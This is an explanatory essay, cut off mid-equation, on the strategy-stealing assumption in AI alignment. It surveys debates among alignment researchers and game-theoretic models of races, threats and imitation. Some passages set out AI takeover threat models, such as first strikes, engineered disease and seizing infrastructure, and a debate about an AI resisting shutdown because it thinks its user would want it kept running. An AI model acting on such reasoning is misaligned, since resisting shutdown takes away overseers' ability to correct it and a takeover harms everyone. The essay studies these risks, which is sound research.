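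The advantage is a one-time gain if the humans' savings then grow as fast as the AI's. If the humans keep spending nine-tenths of each year's returns while the AI reinvests everything, they fall further behind every year, like the investor whose money doubled while the rival's tripled.

Dai also objected that people may care less about the long term now than they would after thinking about it. They would then be giving up something they would later want, and even a one-time loss might destroy much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he, too, worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future. He thought his list of failures should also include the possibility that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

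Scruples can hold people back in a similar way. An actor that doesn't care how it gets resources may gain from methods that others refuse to use. Dai's extreme case was an AI that runs programs capable of suffering, either because they are useful or because nobody with a conscience would do the same. Christiano wasn't sure that an AI could make its strategy uncopyable on purpose, but he agreed that strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority is willing to crush anyone who lacks them.

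### Hubinger's version: equal skill at every goal

The causes Finnveden identified can also operate without an unaligned rival. A developer might build an AI that tries to do whatever its owner asks but is much better at some tasks than at others. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed a version of the assumption for this case. His version holds for a single training procedure if it produces AI that is equally good at pursuing all the goals people might give it.

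To compare very different goals, Hubinger used a measure called optimisation power, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had defined for a single action. An action's optimisation power is the number of times you would have to halve 1 to reach the probability that a random action would serve the goal at least as well. If only one in 1,024 random actions would do so, the action has 10 bits of optimisation power, because halving 1 ten times gives 1/1,024.

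Hubinger extended the definition to a whole model by comparing it with a "quantilizer", an imaginary system that ranks all possible actions by how well they serve a goal and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The model's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ *q**, where *q** is the value of *q* at which the quantilizer performs as well as the model. A model that does as well as random picks from the top tenth of actions has about 3.3 bits of optimisation power, and one that matches random picks from the top millionth has about 20.

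Now let train(*U*) be the model that a training procedure produces for the goal *U*, and let *Y* be the set of goals that people might want to pursue. Hubinger called the procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of

opt_*U*(train(*U*)), over all goals *U* in *Y*,

is small. Some goals are harder to achieve than others, but this doesn't matter, because the measure depends on how the model's results rank among the possible results for the same goal. It does depend on which actions are likely in the random draw. Hubinger suggested giving more weight to simpler ones, and he accepted a commenter's point that the measure should then correct for how long each goal takes to describe.

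Suppose a procedure achieves 20 bits for making money and 10 bits for making people happy. The standard deviation over these two goals is 5 bits, so the procedure strongly favours money. A procedure that achieves 10 bits for both has a standard deviation of zero and meets Hubinger's condition perfectly, but it would still lose to an unaligned AI with 20 bits. The condition therefore does not replace Christiano's requirement that humans be as capable as their rival.

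Hubinger illustrated the danger with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. Suppose he has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it, but is much better at making money than at improving the world. He might give it a lot of power and influence to increase Google's profits, without realising that his other values will be neglected in the long run. Or he might realise it and feel forced to go ahead because competitors are using similar systems. The AI never disobeys him, but most of the resources end up serving whichever of his goals is easiest to measure. Hubinger thought that the training procedures of the time already favoured easily measured goals.

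Another researcher asked him why people couldn't tell such an AI to wait to pursue the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. Pichai could do that if Google had no competitors. But because it has them, he would lose influence by waiting, just as the humans who spend on the present lose influence to a rival who saves.

### Can an AI that defers to people use strategies they don't understand?

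Christiano wanted aligned AI to be "corrigible", which roughly means that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that this conflicts with being competitive. An AI that respects people's mistakes will do worse than one that works out their real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. For example, a user might misjudge which resources matter and see no point in controlling a certain location, building a reputation or starting early on a technology that takes decades to develop. Dai asked how an AI that relies on the user for long-term planning can compete with AIs that plan for themselves.

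Christiano replied that he meant broader instructions than starting a car company. The user could ask the AI to make money while keeping the user in control of it, or to acquire flexible influence. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings had described AI with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow aims when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

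According to Christiano, the narrow designs were for one step in training. The AI that people used would serve their preferences "on reflection", roughly what they would want after thinking carefully under good conditions. It would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of what resources are worth would reflect everything unaligned AIs know about that. He argued that a request to stay in control makes no sense unless the AI serves those preferences, because users often can't tell whether they are in control.

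Suppose the AI wants to buy a remote piece of land for reasons that its user can't follow. An AI that serves the user's preferences on reflection can buy it, if it is right about what the user would think after learning all the facts, but an AI that needs the user to understand the plan can't. Serving preferences on reflection therefore answers Dai's question about competitiveness, but it makes the AI less deferential. Issa Rice, who joined the discussion, pointed out that people reflect because it may change their minds, so an AI that follows the conclusions its user would reach on reflection is likely to make the present user unhappy.

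Dai gave the example of a shutdown button. If the AI believes that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it will resist being switched off, which corrigibility was originally meant to prevent. Christiano replied that an AI that understood people well should be right, on average, when it decided not to defer. He added that designers might still want to make the AI accept correction in every case, as a precaution. But an AI that always stops when told to can't complete a plan that alarms its user, however good the plan is, so the precaution brings back part of Dai's problem.

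There may be a workable design between these two. Dai distinguished plans that a person can understand from plans that a person can only evaluate, for example by following a procedure in which other AIs answer questions and check the reasoning. An AI limited to plans that people can evaluate might match a superhuman strategy, which an AI limited to plans that people understand can't do. The result depends largely on whether the AIs that help with the evaluation are aligned. Christiano thought that the main way to fail was for the AI not to be trying to do the right thing.

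### Good enough or totally false

Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". He valued it because it gives alignment researchers an easier target. They would only have to make aligned AI as good as unaligned AI at gaining flexible influence, rather than build aligned AI that outperforms every rival.

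Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought the details of Christiano's post were excellent but drew the opposite conclusion, that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and not worth further thought. He argued that an unaligned AI could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against people who had no equivalent weapon. Those people would also bicker among themselves and obey laws, customs and taboos that the unaligned AI ignored. Their own AI would probably be less capable because of the alignment tax, for instance if it had to act conservatively and wait for human approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, said the post persuaded him that the assumption was mostly false.

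Most readers who answered a poll attached to the post also doubted the assumption. The 23 respondents estimated how likely it is to be a good enough approximation to act on. Their median answer was 28%, and only four answered above 50%. Byrnes answered 20% and Finnveden 21%. The poll shows only what these readers thought, and people who disagree with a post may be more likely to vote.

Byrnes and Christiano largely agree about what could go wrong and disagree mostly about how much the failures matter in combination. Christiano judged several of them to be minor when he considered them one at a time, but their effects multiply. If the AI in his spending example also doubled its resources through better coordination, while the humans' savings stayed the same, its share of influence would rise from about 9% to about 17%. The AI's starting share of resources matters even more. An AI that began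 with half the world's resources and spent all of them on the future, while humans spent a tenth of theirs, would end up with 91% of the influence.

Like Shah, Christiano thought that a large majority could stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that this would fail in many scenarios even if people had powerful, well-behaved AI on their side. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AI enough to let it act, and the AI may lack the resources it needs. He thought the remedies that might work were extreme. One was to prevent anyone from building such systems, by force if necessary. Another was to rely on friendly AI that is not corrigible. This would remove the conflict that worried Dai, but people would give up the ability to correct the AI.

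## Threats, gambles and waste that cautious actors cannot copy

In Taylor's proof, the coalition gets whatever the outsiders don't, which is true only if the total is fixed. If the total can shrink, what the outsiders fail to get may go to nobody. Suppose all of Christiano's hundred contenders seize resources in a way that destroys half the total. They still have equal shares, but the humans' 99 shares now come to 49.5% of the original total.

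If one side can destroy part of the total that two sides are dividing, it can threaten to make both worse off, and the side that minds the destruction less has the advantage. This threat is impossible when the total is fixed, because one side's loss is always the other's gain.

### The button game

Wei Dai illustrates this with a small game in which players A and B compete for a prize that at most one can win. B cares only about winning. A wants to win too, but would much rather see B win than have both lose.

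| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has three options. A can surrender, which gives B the win. A can press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Or A can pass, and then B gets the same three options, but B's button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

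To solve the game, start with B's decision and work backwards:

1. If A has passed, B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering. So B will press.
2. A can foresee this. If A passes, there is a 60% chance that B wins and a 40% chance that both lose, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
3. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2 for certain. So A surrenders.

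B gets the whole prize without anyone pressing the button, because A knows what B would do. Both players had the same button with the same odds. If A had cared as little about B's victory as B did about A's, A would have gained nothing by surrendering and would have pressed the button, with a 60% chance of winning. A mild preference for B's victory over disaster would not have changed that, because A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A.

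The result depends partly on who moves first. If B moves first and passes, A will pass too, because an even chance of 3 or 2 is worth 2.5 to A, more than either alternative. B therefore expects 1.5 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, so it presses. This creates a 40% chance of disaster, and A's expected result falls to 1.2. A's caution is a handicap in both versions, but someone takes a risk only when B moves first.

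The game isn't quite a counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption as Christiano worded it, because A could press first and would then have a 60% chance of getting all the influence. But by A's own standards, pressing is worse than giving up.

Dai said he was confused that the assumption was so popular among people who work on AI safety, since the world, and technological races in particular, are obviously not zero-sum. He also mentioned that he had failed to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies. Another participant replied that people who invoke the assumption usually want to know why, and how badly, it might fail in a particular situation, rather than taking it for granted.

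### Threats and recklessness

To illustrate his worry about bargaining, Christiano imagined a world in which 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would be threatening to destroy its own 99% to deprive the minority of 1%.

Whether the majority should give in depends on how likely it thinks the minority is to carry out the threat. If the majority refuses, it keeps 99% if the minority is bluffing and loses everything otherwise. If it gives in, it gets 50%. On a simple calculation, it does better to give in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above about 49.5%. This calculation ignores the effect on future threats. Giving in may encourage more of them, while a firm reputation for refusing may prevent them, but a majority that relies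 on its reputation still loses everything if a minority carries out its threat.

Reckless actors gain an advantage without threatening anybody. An actor that doesn't care whether the world survives can use a technology that is productive but might cause extinction, and cautious actors can't use it without running the same risk. The reckless actor can also make commitments that help it in negotiations but might sacrifice part of the universe.

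Christiano worried less about recklessness because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are careless, but he did not think the difference was large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He added that this is a fact about technology that could change, and that he could easily be wrong about it even today.

He compares two causes of extinction but doesn't estimate how much cautious actors lose by holding back. In the button game, they lose the entire prize even though no accident occurs. Developers face a similar pressure whenever a race tempts them to cut safety work.

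### A race for the second galaxy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had named as someone who uses the assumption, defended a limited version of it. He argued that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be close to unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the very long term, because such people mostly want long-run resources and the supply of those is nearly fixed. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a different state and destroys everything it reaches. He also accepted that copying might require very unpleasant measures, like living in a bunker to avoid engineered diseases and limiting one's exposure to outside ideas.

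Dai replied that the supply isn't fixed if the contenders use up resources in the race to claim more. He gave a model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns to speed up or strengthen its colonisation effort, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to the amounts they burn. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

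The first part is what A has left of the original galaxy, and the second is A's share of the new one. A does best where burning slightly more would lose exactly as much as it gained, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The players are identical, so in equilibrium *a* = *b*, and the equation gives 0.25 for each. Both burn half of what they started with and split the second galaxy equally. Each finishes with 0.75, but could have had almost 1 if both had burned next to nothing.

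A promise to burn less is hard to keep. Suppose both players agree to burn only 0.01, which would leave each with 0.99. If A secretly burns 0.09 instead, A wins nine-tenths of the second galaxy and finishes with 1.31, while B gets 0.59.

Copying works perfectly in this model, since both players get equal shares, but a quarter of the total value is lost. The loss grows with the number of players. If a hundred players share the first galaxy and compete separately for the second, the same calculation implies that together they burn 99% of the first galaxy, or almost half the total value.

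The humans in Christiano's example could avoid most of that waste by acting together, but they would then lose some of their share. Suppose an unaligned AI owns 1% of the first galaxy and a united humanity owns the other 99%. In the equilibrium of Dai's model, the AI burns everything it has. Humanity burns only 0.09 of a galaxy and gets nine-tenths of the second galaxy, for a final total of 1.80. The AI finishes with 0.10, which raises its share of the resources from 1% to about 5%. If humanity had copied the AI and burned everything too, it would have kept its 99% share but finished with 0.99 instead of 1.80.

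### How much would colonists burn?

The model assumes that burning more resources always wins more, which Greenblatt doubted. As he understood it, a civilisation could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum possible speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning the rest would gain it little. He said he had not looked into the question seriously and might be totally wrong.

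Dai pointed out that the energy needed to speed up a probe rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light. A probe may also have to carry fuel to slow down at its destination, which makes it heavier to launch. If arriving first is decisive, competitors might put almost all their resources into speed. Another participant replied that extra speed soon stops mattering. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, for instance, multiplies the energy needed by about three and a half but shortens the journey by less than 1%. Turning stars into fuel also takes time, and by the time colonists halfway out had done it, the frontier would probably have moved far beyond them.

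Dai conceded that his argument about speed was not conclusive. He suggested that competitors could still gain by sending more ships, including warships. If probes can travel only a limited distance, perhaps ten times the average gap between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle of the expansion would also have many new targets within reach and a reason to burn their resources.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives another reason why the number of stops matters. In his model, colonists settle around a star, build up their colony and launch "seeds" towards stars farther out, where new colonists do the same. Hanson argues that if nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only colonists whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed tend to stay near the leading edge. Colonists who stop to enjoy what they have found fall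 behind, so after enough generations only those who don't stop remain at the frontier, even if hardly anyone wanted that at the start.

*Space races*, a paper on how fast civilisations might settle the universe, notes that this selection can be strong in Hanson's model because the hops are short and there are many generations. It contrasts this with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's model of long-range colonisation, which uses limited resources and has few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* reports that, in their model, a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe then copies itself and sends probes to all the stars in its galaxy. With few generations, selection has much less time to favour the fastest. But *Space races* points out that this model is not optimised for speed, and that competition within the expanding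 civilisation might lead to different strategies.

Waste at the frontier also might not spread everywhere. In 1998 Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure to race would apply only at the borders between regions, which might leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

None of these models settles how much a race would waste, because that depends on technology nobody has built. Greenblatt's second reason for optimism was that the competitors could negotiate. Hanson also thought coordination was crucial. He wrote in a later essay (2008) that the mix of rapacious and restrained colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour.

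Dai did not think that easy negotiation would make the assumption hold. The players in the button game can also negotiate easily, and they reach an efficient result, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both. But A still does badly, because only B can credibly threaten to risk disaster. The possibility of war gives an advantage to whoever is more willing to fight, even if no war ever happens.

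Dai's other exception, which involved no conflict, was a proposed use of black holes that would make the value of resources grow faster than their quantity. If value grew with the square of the quantity, for example, two actors who split the universe equally would each get a quarter of the maximum value. The split would waste half the value, and both actors would do better on average by tossing a coin for the whole universe.

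### Competitors who want the waste

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between competition that harms everyone and competition that favours some values over others. An arms race harms everyone if both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and more money to spend on other things. Each side then has a reason to sign a treaty if it can trust the other to keep it. Dai's race for the second galaxy has the same structure. Carlsmith was optimistic that coordination could prevent many such losses, partly because nobody involved wants them.

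He was more worried about values that are inherently better at competing. His main example was a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose an AI could burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. An AI that wants paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it has a reason to accept an agreement that nobody burns anything. A locust has no other use for the galaxy, so it would refuse the agreement, and anyone who held back unilaterally would fall behind.

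This could happen even if everyone had perfectly aligned AI. Unlike the alignment tax, the disadvantage Carlsmith described comes from the goal itself, so better alignment techniques wouldn't remove it.

Ordinary competitors could have milder versions of the same advantage. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the work of making sure they share its values. An agent that thinks less before acting may get ahead, even if acting so soon is a mistake by its own standards. The most competitive political systems might also involve tyranny or suffering that good people would refuse to impose. Carlsmith thought a century of success for liberal economies was too little evidence to rule this out.

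He admitted that the locust example was "a little cheat-sy", because he had chosen the rival's values to defeat coordination. One can probably imagine a rival with an advantage over any set of values, but the assumption matters in practice only for rivals that are likely to exist. Greenblatt thought strongly locust-like values were unlikely. Carlsmith was less reassured, because competition can change what agents want. Agents that come to value power for its own sake may outcompete those that want it for something else, so a population could become more locust-like over time without anyone intending it.

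Locusts would do less damage if people could easily defend what they already held. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked might reduce the future's value by about 20%. That estimate assumes locusts would take almost everything if attack had the advantage and almost nothing if defence did. The 80% is a guess, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people were about space warfare.

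An advantage for defence would also make it more important to arrive first, since latecomers couldn't take a galaxy from whoever had claimed it. This might intensify the race for unclaimed galaxies. The same commenter listed such a race as a separate danger because it could disadvantage people who want time to reflect before they launch anything. The commenter also listed vacuum decay. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, defenders would need to prevent it everywhere, however well they could protect their own territory.

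According to Carlsmith, the usual remedy for locusts is to limit competition. A government might forbid anyone to create agents with such values, or restrict colonisation and the build-up of military power. He thought the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he found it frightening. Anyone powerful enough to enforce the limits could also impose a tyranny or stop all further growth and learning. The limits might also fail if the civilisation later met a more competitive one.

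### First strikes

An unaligned AI on Earth wouldn't need to win a long race if it could eliminate its rivals at once. The reader who compared the situation to a gunfight thought that, with current technology, a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning, because attack is much easier than defence. Such a group would probably hide until it was ready. If it had even a 50% chance of eliminating everyone else, humanity's expected share would fall from 99% to about half, whatever happened if the attack failed.

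Humans could also strike first, but only if they knew whom to attack. The AI knows where the humans are, but the humans may not know that a hostile AI exists, and until they find out, having 99 times its resources doesn't help them.

Byrnes doubted that even well-behaved AI could stop out-of-control systems, and thought that better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies were also unlikely to solve the problem.

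Defense is difficult partly because an attacker can choose where to attack. Suppose there are five ways to take over the world, such as releasing an engineered disease or seizing critical infrastructure, and defenders have a 90% chance of blocking each one. If the outcomes are independent and the attacker can try all five, the defenders have a 59% chance of blocking them all. Adding layers of protection against each kind of attack improves those odds, but excellent protection against four kinds doesn't help with the fifth.

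The law also handicaps defenders. A defensive AI that serves a company or a government has to respect property and borders, or its owners will have to answer for what it does. It may need permission to shut down someone else's system, and the owner may refuse because they don't believe the system is dangerous. A hostile AI can break into computers and pay accomplices with stolen money. However, the defender can use public trust, large budgets and the help of the police and army, which an outlaw can't easily get. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters most, and the balance probably depends on the kind of attack.

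Christiano suggests that a majority could stop a dangerous minority, which is a better reply to threats and gambles than copying them. In his bargaining example, the 99% don't need their own doomsday weapon if they can prevent the 1% from building one. In Dai's game, A would have no reason to surrender if someone took away B's button. But the majority has to act before the minority can carry out its plan. To do that, it must recognise the danger, agree on a response and have enough control over other people's technology to enforce it. The stronger the attacker's advantage, the earlier the majority has to intervene and the weaker its evidence will be that the threat is real.

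## Models and tournaments in which agents copy the best performer

Even if a strategy as good as the leader's exists, a follower often copies whoever is doing best, which is simpler than searching for that strategy. Economists and biologists have studied when copying the best performer is a good rule.

### A rule that is hard to beat

*Unbeatable Imitation*, by the economists Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), starts from an experiment in which people played a market game against computers that used various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every computer except the one that followed "imitate the best". A player who uses this rule copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round, and otherwise repeats their own. The published version (2012) uses the more exact name "imitate-if-better".

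Duersch and colleagues studied symmetric two-player games that the same players repeat forever. They asked how large a lead an opponent could build over the imitator, measured as the sum of the differences between their payoffs in each round. To find a limit that holds for every opponent, they assumed the worst possible one, who knows the imitator's rule and first action, never makes a mistake and cares only about her lead.

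Duersch and colleagues' first example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get nothing. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving. His opponent can go straight and take a 3-point lead, but he will then copy her and go straight in every later round. She can't gain on him again, because if she swerved she would score less than him in that round. Her total lead never exceeds 3 points, the most anyone can gain in one round. They proved that this limit holds in every symmetric game with two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma.

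The rule protects the imitator's position relative to the opponent, but it doesn't protect their total score. After the opponent's first move, both drivers crash in every round and score nothing. If the opponent had cared about her own score instead of her lead, she would have swerved every time, and both would have earned 3 points a round. Equal shares likewise didn't prevent waste in Wei Dai's race for the second galaxy.

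### How to exploit an imitator

The opponent gains only when she plays an action that beats the imitator's current one, and he then copies her action. To gain again, she needs an action that beats the one he copied. With a finite list of actions, she can keep gaining forever only if this chain returns to an earlier action. Duersch and colleagues proved that an opponent can build an unlimited lead if and only if the game contains such a cycle. A cycle needs at least three actions, because two actions can't each beat the other.

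Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game with a cycle. The winner of a round gains one point and the loser loses one, so each win shifts the score difference by two points in the winner's favor.

| Round | Imitator | Opponent | Opponent's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Paper, copied from round 1 | Scissors | 4 |
| 3 | Scissors, copied from round 2 | Rock | 6 |
| 4 | Rock, copied from round 3 | Paper | 8 |

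After 100 rounds the lead is 200 points. A player who ignored the opponent and chose at random would break even on average.

Many contests that economists study don't have this structure. Duersch and colleagues showed that the imitator never falls behind by more than the maximum possible in one round in standard models of public goods, shared resources and some kinds of competition between two firms. In these models, a player's lead is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on her own action and one that depends only on her opponent's. One big jump then gains as much as several small steps, so she gains nothing extra by drawing the imitator through a series of small steps. Their companion paper, *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), proves the same limit for a related class of games.

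Their list also includes an arms race, but that result depends on their conditions, which imply that doubling a lead doubles its benefit. Suppose that the better-armed side gains 2 points and the other side loses 2, however small the gap, and that a medium arsenal costs 3 points and a large one 6. A medium arsenal then beats none, by −1 to −2, and a large arsenal beats a medium one, by −4 to −5. But having no arsenal beats having a large one, by −2 to −4, because the large one costs more than winning is worth. The opponent can therefore build a medium arsenal while the imitator has none, build a large one when the imitator copies the medium one, disarm when the imitator copies the large one, and start again. Both sides lose points in every round, but the imitator always loses more.

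A third player can make imitation exploitable even in an ordinary market. In an example from *Unbeatable Imitation*, three firms sell the same product, which costs 10 per unit to make and sells for 100 minus the total number of units. Two of the firms cooperate against an imitator:

1. The imitator produces nothing, and the other two produce 22.5 units each. The price is 55, and they earn 1,012.5 each.
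2. The imitator copies them and produces 22.5. One of the two now produces nothing, while the other produces 68 and pushes the price down to 9.5, which is below cost. The big producer loses 34, the imitator loses 11.25 and the idle firm loses nothing.
3. The idle firm did best, so the imitator copies it and produces nothing. The cycle starts again, and the two partners take turns at making the loss.

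All the guarantees assume that the imitator sees what his opponent did and earned, can copy her perfectly before the next round, and faces payoffs that never change. If he also copied opponents who had merely tied with him, a rival in a price war could exploit him. When both earned nothing, she could raise her price, wait for him to follow, and then undercut him step by step until both earned nothing again.

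### The social learning tournament

Copying is more useful when the main difficulty is finding out what works. In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues studied this problem with a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. They received 104 entries, each a strategy for deciding when to copy and when to learn by trial and error.

The simulated agents could choose among 100 behaviours with different payoffs. A few paid very well, most did not, and any payoff could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

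- "Innovate" gave it the exact payoff of a randomly chosen behaviour it didn't yet know.
- "Observe" showed it what one or more other agents were doing and earning, with some errors.
- "Exploit" let it use a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff.

Only the last move earned anything, so an agent gave up a payoff in every round it spent learning. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which usually inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

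The best strategies copied almost all the time, although most theories at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and innovating would win. The winner, *discountmachine*, chose Observe, the copying move, for at least 95% of its learning moves. When the organisers changed it so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

Rendell and colleagues had not expected this, since innovating carried no greater penalty than copying and 53% of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, usually because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying still worked because the agents being watched had already discarded their worse options. If the average behaviour earns 10 points, an innovator can expect to discover one worth 10. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, an agent that uses the better of two behaviours it knows earns 15 on average,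 and one that uses the best of five earns about 23. Anyone who copies these agents benefits from their search. In simulations where copiers couldn't benefit from this filtering, copying did badly.

The winner was also careful about old information. It remembered how many rounds ago, *i*, it had learned that a behaviour paid *w*, and estimated the chance *p* that a payoff changes in any round. It then valued the behaviour at

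*w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*),

where *m* is its estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose it saw a behaviour paying 30 points five rounds ago, and the average is 10. If payoffs change with a probability of 1% per round, it values the behaviour at about 29. If they change with a probability of 10%, the value falls to about 22, and after 20 rounds to about 12. Successful strategies also learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped and otherwise used what they knew.

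The ranking hardly changed when the organisers added larger errors to what copiers saw. Copying remained useful even when it gave no information about payoffs, because an agent's choice is informative by itself. Similarly, a developer that sees a rival try several methods and keep one learns something even if the rival publishes no results.

But the agents in the tournament couldn't hide what they were doing, whereas companies often can. A behaviour's payoff also stayed the same however many agents used it, so a copier lost nothing by sharing it with the agent that had found it. A company that copies a product usually has to share the customers with the company that first made it.

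The copiers also needed a source of new behaviours. In populations made up entirely of copiers, payoffs stayed high only if agents sometimes picked up, by mistake, a behaviour that nobody had shown them. The winner and runner-up kept their places even without such mistakes when they competed against strategies that innovated. But their success lowered the average payoff. When all the finalists competed together, agents earned less than some lower-ranked strategies earned on their own, an effect Rendell and colleagues called parasitic.

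### What happens when copiers multiply

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, had already shown how copying can spread without making a population better off. He imagined a species, the "snerdwump", whose environment is always in one of two states, each suited to a different behaviour. An animal's fitness starts at *w*. The right behaviour adds *b*, and the wrong one subtracts *b*. In each generation, a disturbance to the environment occurs with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely.

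Some snerdwumps investigate the environment themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort costs them a fraction *c* of the benefit, so their fitness is

*w* + *b*(1 − *c*).

The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, who may also have copied. If a fraction *p* of the population copies, the chance that a copied behaviour comes from an animal that investigated the environment *t* generations ago is *p*^(*t* − 1)(1 − *p*). The behaviour is still worth *b* only if nothing has disturbed the environment since then, which has a probability of (1 − *u*)^*t*. After a disturbance it is as likely to be wrong as right, so its expected benefit is zero. If copying is free, adding up all the possible ages gives copiers a fitness of

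*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

Rogers drew his main graph for *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8. Investigating is then expensive, the environment is very unstable, and an animal that investigates has a fitness of 1.10 whatever the others do. The formulas give these values:

| Share of copiers | Fitness of a copier | Average fitness of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 |
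| 25% | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first copiers do very well because almost everyone they might copy has checked the environment recently. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment, so a copied behaviour is no better than a guess.

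Natural selection favours copying as long as copiers do better than the others, so their share rises to about 56% and stops. At that point, everyone has a fitness of 1.10, the same as if copying had never appeared. In a more stable environment, with *u* at 0.1, copiers make up almost 99% of the population, but the average fitness is still 1.10. When information lasts longer, a few investigators can support many more copiers, and selection adds copiers until their advantage is gone.

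*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reports a similar pattern in a game with changing payoffs, where the fitness of pure copiers falls steadily towards zero as their share of the population grows.

Rogers's copiers are less capable than those in the tournament. They choose whom to copy at random, can't investigate for themselves when their information looks old, and copy animals that know only one behaviour and so can't choose the best of several to perform. Rendell and colleagues found that the payoff from copying depends on how agents copy. Among the ten finalists, strategies that used copying for a larger share of their learning had slightly higher average payoffs (correlation 0.16). Among poor strategies, those that copied more had much lower payoffs (correlation −0.71).

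The value of copying can also depend on the copier's own ability. In simulations described in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, selection favoured copying most strongly among agents of intermediate capacity, and more strongly in complex environments than in simple ones.

### Imitation and the incentive to innovate

Being copied harms nobody in Rogers's model, where the investigators' fitness is 1.10 however many imitators they have. But when a company pays for research, a rival that copies the result takes some of the profit, and the company may then do less research. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, showed that a little imitation usually speeds up progress, contrary to the traditional conclusion in economics that easier imitation slows it.

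In their model, each industry has two firms that do research to reduce their costs. A firm that has fallen behind must draw level before it can take the lead. It can catch up through its own research or by imitation, which costs nothing and succeeds at an average rate of *h* times a year. If *h* is 2, for example, a follower that does no research catches up after six months on average.

A firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much innovating would raise its profit. Suppose a leader earns 1, a follower earns nothing, and level firms earn a third each because competition forces them to cut prices. A level firm that moves ahead gains two thirds. A follower that draws level gains only a third, and a leader that already earns almost everything has little reason to go further. Research is therefore most intense when the firms are level and each wants to escape the competition. Two firms are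 then also trying to advance the technology, instead of one.

Imitation has two opposite effects on research. It shortens the time an innovator can expect to stay ahead, so each firm does less research. But it also helps followers catch up more often, so more industries have firms that are level with each other, which is when firms do the most research.

The simplest version of the model, in which no firm can be more than one step ahead, shows how the effects combine. A level firm's research effort, *x*, measured as its expected number of innovations a year, satisfies

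*x*²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*x* = *G*/*β*,

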